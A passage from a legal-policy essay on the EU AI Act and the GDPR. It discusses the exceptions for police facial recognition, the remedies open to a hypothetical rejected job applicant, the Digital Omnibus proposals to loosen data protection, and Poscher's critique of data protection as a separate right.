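The Parliament's position also included a broader ban on emotion recognition, which covered policing and border control. Under the adopted Act, border authorities may use software that is supposed to detect lies, as long as it meets the high-risk requirements. The police do not always have to tell people when they use emotion recognition, so the Act protects people less on this point than the proposal did.

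Some commentators think broader bans would do harm. The Tony Blair Institute's *Inferential Biometrics* accepts that an outright ban on emotion recognition might protect fundamental rights, but expects it to hold back useful innovation too. It notes that firms use systems that infer things from people's bodies to check customers' ages and improve patient care. In Biometric Update's *EAB seminar plays down EU parliament's biometrics ethics concerns*, Emilio Mordini of the University of Haifa suggests that the EU's ethical concerns about biometrics may be excessive, though the seminar also included warnings about the risks of categorisation. The benefits the institute cites are a reason to treat uses differently, which the Act does to some extent, but they do not explain why it should protect cashiers from emotion recognition and not customers.

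Two further bans partly match the Parliament's 2021 resolution. The ban on untargeted scraping covers the way Clearview gathered its images. Article 5 also forbids using only profiling or personality traits to predict that someone will commit a crime. This second ban generally does not cover predictions about places, so it does little to protect residents of a supposed crime hotspot.

### The exceptions for live facial recognition

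In the 2025 article that PubAffairs Bruxelles reprinted, González Fuster writes that the Act bans systems whose risks are too high, "except when they are prohibited but nevertheless allowed". Her main example is police facial recognition in public places, which she calls probably the Act's least subtle "Trojan horse". She does not explain the image, but it fits her 2020 warning that police exemptions could undermine a general law on AI.

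The adopted Act allows the police to use live identification for three purposes: to search for missing people and victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation; to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life; and to look for suspects in serious crimes listed in Annex II, such as murder, rape and armed robbery.

In recital 33, the legislators argue that in these narrowly defined situations the public interest outweighs the risks. The safeguards are considerable. The police may use the technology only to confirm the identity of a specific person they are looking for. They must first complete a fundamental rights impact assessment and obtain authorisation from a court or an independent authority whose decision is binding. In an emergency they can start without authorisation but must request it within 24 hours. If it is refused, they must stop at once and delete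 the data.

The Act also does not by itself authorise the police to use live identification. Each member state decides whether to allow it, and those that do must first pass a law, which can be stricter than the Act. EDRi points out that the Law Enforcement Directive contained no clear ban on processing biometric data, so in that respect the Act restricts police powers. This weakens the "Trojan horse" charge if González Fuster means that the Act created a power the police could not otherwise have had.

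The charge is more convincing as a warning about what the exceptions make normal. To find one abducted child, a system has to scan the face of everyone who walks past the camera, and almost none of them are suspects. The court that authorises the search considers the case for finding the child, but the passers-by have no say. Once a city has installed the cameras, the police can also search the recordings later under looser rules. Article 26(10) exempts them from authorisation when they first try to identify a possible suspect from facts directly linked to a crime. González Fuster's study with Nadolna Peeters included the option of regulating live and later searches in the same way, but the legislators did not adopt it.

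## The AI Act, the GDPR and what an affected person can claim

The AI Act leaves data protection law in force. In her 2026 article *Caught Between AI and the AI Hype*, González Fuster argues that the European Commission has since set out to weaken that law so that companies can develop AI more easily. How much people could lose depends on what they can claim under the GDPR and whether the AI Act gives them equivalent claims.

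### How the two laws fit together

Under Article 2(7) of the AI Act, EU data protection law continues to apply whenever someone processes personal data in connection with the Act. An employer that buys a CV-sorting tool with a CE mark still needs a legal basis under the GDPR to process applications with it. According to Recital 63, classifying a system as high-risk does not make its use lawful under other laws. The tool can meet every requirement of the AI Act while the employer breaks the GDPR, for example by keeping the CVs for years without a reason.

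González Fuster discusses the relationship between the AI Act and the GDPR briefly in the 2026 article and refers readers to her chapter in the commentary on the Act. She notes that the Act is itself partly data protection law, because some of its provisions have the treaty article on data protection as their legal basis. But it does not try to protect people by reducing how much personal data companies process. She was surprised that the Commission's guidelines on prohibited practices seemed to suggest otherwise, by linking the availability of personal data to a higher risk of manipulation. In her view, the Act enables more processing, as long as that processing respects fundamental rights.

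Her example is the rule that lets providers use sensitive data to correct bias. A provider cannot easily check whether its tool ranks applicants from ethnic minorities lower without knowing which applicants belong to those minorities. Before using sensitive data, the provider must establish that synthetic or anonymised data would not work. It must then restrict access to the sensitive data and record why it needed them. The rule does not allow anyone to rank applicants by ethnic origin. The 2026 amendment, in Article 4a, extended this permission beyond high-risk systems.

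### A rejected job applicant

Suppose a supermarket chain uses a tool to score job applications out of 100 and interviews only people who score above 60. One applicant scores 38 and receives a standard rejection by email. The legal texts and case law show what she could do, although González Fuster's article does not work through such a case or compare the remedies in the AI Act and the GDPR.

| Claim | Who can make it | Main limit | When it applies |
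|---|---|---|---|
| Access to data (GDPR, Article 15) | Data subject | Trade secrets and other people's rights can narrow the answer | Now |
| Rectification (GDPR, Article 16) | Data subject | Covers inaccurate or incomplete data | Now |
| Objection (GDPR, Article 21) | Data subject | Only if the processing rests on a public task or a legitimate interest, except for direct marketing | Now |
| Limits on automated decisions (GDPR, Article 22) | Data subject | Only for solely automated decisions with serious effects | Now |
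| Complaint and court action (GDPR, Articles 77 to 79) | Data subject | Must concern a breach of the GDPR | Now |
| Compensation (GDPR, Article 82) | Anyone harmed by a breach | The claimant must prove damage | Now |
| Complaint (AI Act, Article 85) | Any person or organisation | No right to a decision on the complaint | Since August 2026, but most high-risk duties start in December 2027 |
| Explanation (AI Act, Article 86) | Affected person | Only for decisions based on certain high-risk systems | In doubt until December 2027 |

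The applicant would normally start by requesting access to her data. The chain has a month to reply, or up to three if the request is complex, and must give her a copy, including the score. She does not have to say why she wants it. In a 2023 case about a dental patient, the Court of Justice held that people can request their data even to prepare a lawsuit against the controller.

If the tool recorded two years of work experience instead of four, she can have the mistake corrected, but she cannot demand a higher score just because she disagrees with it. The Court similarly held in *Nowak* (2017) that an exam candidate cannot use the right to rectification to change wrong answers. An objection would not help much after a rejection, though it might stop the chain from keeping her CV for future vacancies.

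### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts solely automated decisions, could help the applicant more. Recital 71 mentions online recruitment without human involvement as an example. The restriction does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it or if the person explicitly consents. When an employer relies on the contract or consent exception, the applicant can still demand human review, give her own view and contest the decision.

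The chain might reply that a recruiter signs off every rejection. The credit agency in the SCHUFA case similarly argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision. A woman who had been refused a loan had asked SCHUFA how it calculated her score. The agency described its method in general terms but treated the weighting of the factors as a trade secret. In December 2023 the Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the woman would have had no effective remedy, since the lender did not know how the score was calculated and SCHUFA would not have had to explain it.

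The judgment concerned credit scoring, but its reasoning would also fit a recruitment platform that scores candidates and sends the results to employers. The supermarket chain's case is less certain because it runs the tool itself. Article 22 should apply if its recruiter merely confirms the scores, but probably does not if she reads each application and often departs from the ranking, even though the tool may have influenced her.

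In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, in February 2025, the Court explained what people can find out about such decisions. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated credit check rated her as a poor risk. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the credit agency had actually applied to her data. Handing over an algorithm would not be enough. One possible explanation was to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

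The applicant could therefore ask whether she would have reached an interview with another year of experience or without a gap in her employment. If the company invokes trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which decides how much she may see. This makes the right to an explanation much harder to evade, but the right still applies only if the decision falls under Article 22.

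She can complain to the data protection authority free of charge, and can sue if the authority rejects her complaint or gives her no news for three months. In another judgment involving SCHUFA, also in December 2023, the Court held that national courts must fully review the authority's decisions. She can also sue the chain directly. She can be compensated for distress as well as financial loss, but would have to show that the breach caused the harm. None of these claims entitles her to the job, and if she suspects discrimination she would also need to rely on equality law.

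### What the AI Act adds

The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act gave affected people neither a right to complain nor a right to an explanation. The European Parliament asked for both in June 2023, along with a right to challenge the supervisory authority in court. The final Act includes the first two rights but not the third.

Article 85 is open to more people than the GDPR's complaint procedure. A trade union could complain about the CV tool without naming a rejected applicant, and so could a researcher who had tested it. This also helps people whom a system affects without identifying them. But the market surveillance authority only has to take the complaint into account in its work. The Act does not oblige it to investigate or to give the complainant a decision, although national law may. The Act also has no compensation rule of its own. The Commission proposed a separate directive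 on AI liability in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025.

The right to an explanation in Article 86 fills a gap in the GDPR because it also covers decisions that a human makes based on a system's output. If the chain's recruiter really considered the application, Article 22 of the GDPR might not apply, but the applicant could still ask about the tool's role and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide such a right, so it matters most when a person and a system decide together. González Fuster notes that some scholars regard the Act as a useful addition to the GDPR, and cites Francesca Palmiotto's description of "a new set of legal tools to challenge AI-driven decisions".

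For now, the applicant might not be able to use Article 86. It has formally applied since August 2026, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify the CV tool as high-risk have been postponed until December 2027. Even after that, the exemption for older systems may let the chain refuse an explanation if it uses a model that was already on the market and has not changed significantly. The GDPR has no such exemption.

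### How the right was "ambushed"

González Fuster describes GDPR remedies as a path on which people learn at each step about the next. The controller has to inform them of their right of access. Its reply to an access request must mention the data protection authority, which must tell them that they can go to court. Someone who knew nothing about data protection law can therefore end up bringing a case. If legislators remove one step, some people will never reach the later ones.

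Her 2026 article explains why she thinks the EU has begun to do this. She sees no inherent conflict between data protection law and AI, because the law sets conditions for processing rather than preventing it. After the EU adopted the AI Act, the main task should have been to apply it together with the GDPR.

According to González Fuster, the idea spread that the AI Act and the GDPR were holding AI back. She cites scholars who call the claim that data protection hinders innovation a myth, and others who see no competitive disadvantage for companies that comply with both laws. She places the political turning point at the 2024 report on European competitiveness by Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank. Draghi called the choice between stronger safeguards and lighter rules to promote innovation "unavoidable". He also argued that Europeans could always enjoy fundamental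 rights only if Europe became more productive. González Fuster reads this as a break with decades in which the EU had pursued stronger rights and economic growth together.

That reading is a little one-sided. In the same passage, Draghi wrote that Europe should preserve equity and social inclusion while becoming more productive. González Fuster says only that the change of direction coincided with the report, which does not establish that the report caused it. But the Commission cited Draghi in the communication that launched its programme to simplify EU law, and she points out that this communication did not mention fundamental rights.

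The Commission next proposed changes to the GDPR in the Digital Omnibus of November 2025, partly to support AI. This proposal is separate from the law that amended the AI Act in July 2026. The Commission called its changes technical and said they would preserve the existing level of protection. González Fuster objects that it did not explain how it had assessed whether they were proportionate. She adds that the only right the proposal expressly aimed to promote was the freedom to conduct a business.

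She therefore does not put the main blame on the AI Act. Critics cited it, together with the GDPR, as evidence that Europe had too many rules, and the Commission then proposed to loosen both. Her view of EU data protection law is gloomier here than it was in 2025. She offers no detailed programme in response, but concludes that sacrificing data protection for AI, or slowly dismantling it for the sake of "some AI promises", is probably an extremely problematic policy.

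### What the Digital Omnibus could change for the applicant

The most far-reaching proposal would have narrowed the definition of personal data. Information would no longer have been personal data for an organisation that could not itself identify the person, even if someone else could. The supermarket chain would still have had to comply with the GDPR because it knows the applicant's name. But if it sent her CV to the software company under a code number, the company might have treated the CV as outside the GDPR and used it to improve its product.

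The Commission said it was only clarifying the Court's case law. González Fuster replied that the change would narrow the definition, because the GDPR also takes account of means of identification available to "another person". CERRE's *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026), a paper from a Brussels think tank, reports that the change was dropped after a joint opinion from the EU's data protection authorities. CERRE shares her concern that such a change would affect the scope of the right itself.

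The proposal on access requests could hurt the applicant more directly. Controllers could refuse a request, or charge for it, if the person "abuses" the right for purposes other than protecting their data. González Fuster calls this extremely ambiguous. If an applicant requested her score to prove discrimination, the chain could argue that her purpose has nothing to do with data protection. At present, the Court's judgment on the dental patient protects her against that argument.

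The Commission also proposed letting controllers leave out some of the information they must give people if they can reasonably assume that people already have it. González Fuster sees this as another obstacle to a remedy. It might not affect the applicant, however, because the exemption would not cover automated decision-making or cases where the controller passes the data to others.

González Fuster does not discuss the proposed change to Article 22, although it could matter a great deal in recruitment. Under the proposal, an employer could rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision. The data protection authorities' guidelines on the current rule accept that an employer with tens of thousands of applications may need automated shortlisting. A shop with 50 applicants would struggle to show the same need, but under the proposal it could argue that the availability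 of a human recruiter was irrelevant.

Other proposals concern the data used to build AI systems. Developers could keep sensitive data they did not need, such as a reference to trade union membership in an old CV, if removing them took disproportionate effort. They would first have to try to avoid collecting such data, and they could not disclose them or use them to produce outputs. González Fuster objects that this exemption is specifically for unnecessary processing, whereas the rule on bias correction applies only when the data are needed. She also criticises the idea that a company relying on its legitimate interests should consider whether its project benefits the data subject or society at large. She thinks data subjects are usually the best judges of what benefits them.

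A regulation on GDPR enforcement has already written one restriction into law. From April 2027, authorities will be able to use an "early resolution" procedure for some cross-border complaints about data subjects' rights. González Fuster expects this to affect many complaints against large technology companies. The procedure would not normally cover complaints against a local supermarket chain, but it might cover those against an international recruitment platform.

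Someone can oppose these changes and still think the GDPR could be improved. In *If it ain't broke, don't fix it?*, Kloza, Drechsler and colleagues asked ten scholars to propose amendments on subjects such as consent, automated decisions and data security, on the condition that they did not reduce the protection of fundamental rights. The article predates the Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal, but it shows that there are ways to reform the GDPR other than simplifying it.

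### Poscher's case against a separate right

Ralf Poscher, a German legal scholar, questions González Fuster's assumption that data protection should be a fundamental right of its own. Poscher (2022) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Right to Data Protection* that AI has made this idea untenable. Courts traditionally treat each collection, storage or combination of personal data as a separate interference that someone must justify. With self-learning systems, even the programmers may not know which data the system used, how often or with what weight, in which case nobody can count the interferences or justify each one.

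Poscher also thinks the traditional approach produces absurd results. When he was vice dean of a law faculty, the university's alumni network refused to give him the addresses of the faculty's graduates because they had not consented. He sees no danger to any of the graduates' other rights in such a case.

He would instead treat data protection as an early warning system for all other fundamental rights. The state should not collect lists of people's religious beliefs, for instance, because someone could later use them to discriminate. Courts would ask what danger a whole system poses to liberty or equality, and would disregard the small risks of everyday digital life. They would expect a risk analysis and measures to deal with errors, but would not need to know exactly how the system processed each piece of data.

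Poscher's approach could appeal to the rejected applicant because it directly addresses whether the tool treated her unfairly. She probably cares more about that than about whether the chain had a legal basis for processing her CV. The approach also resembles the AI Act in focusing on a system's risks, and it raises the same problem of who assesses them. A company assessing its own tool may see no danger to equality where a rejected applicant would.

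González Fuster does not mention Poscher in the 2026 article, but her account of the right suggests a partial reply to him. Poscher criticizes a right that works like property, so that any use of data without permission infringes it. González Fuster's three-part right allows processing, so it does not work that way. The opacity of automated processing is also a weak reason to abolish the right if the right was created because of that opacity.

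*Conceptions of Data Protection and Privacy*, edited by Poscher and Orrù (2026), includes Poscher's chapter "Resubstantivising Data Protection Rights" and González Fuster's "European Data Protection Law: Don't Let It Be (Forever) Misunderstood".

Case law since 2022 has weakened Poscher's argument about opacity. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the Court required an explanation that the person could understand, not a record of every operation. A company may be able to give such an explanation by testing how the result changes with different data. Some systems may be too complex even for that, but one could equally conclude that employers should not use them to reject people.

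Poscher's claim that the Court always cites Article 8 of the Charter together with another right, most often privacy, is better supported but overstated. The Court usually does this, but in *Commission v Hungary* (2014), about the early dismissal of the Hungarian data protection commissioner, it derived the need for independent supervision from Article 8(3) and the corresponding treaty article, without relying on privacy.

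Under Poscher's approach, legislators could keep the GDPR, including a right of access as an ordinary statutory right, but they could also remove that right more easily. If they did, the applicant would have to persuade a court that equality or another fundamental right required access to her score, possibly before she had seen any evidence that the tool had discriminated against her.
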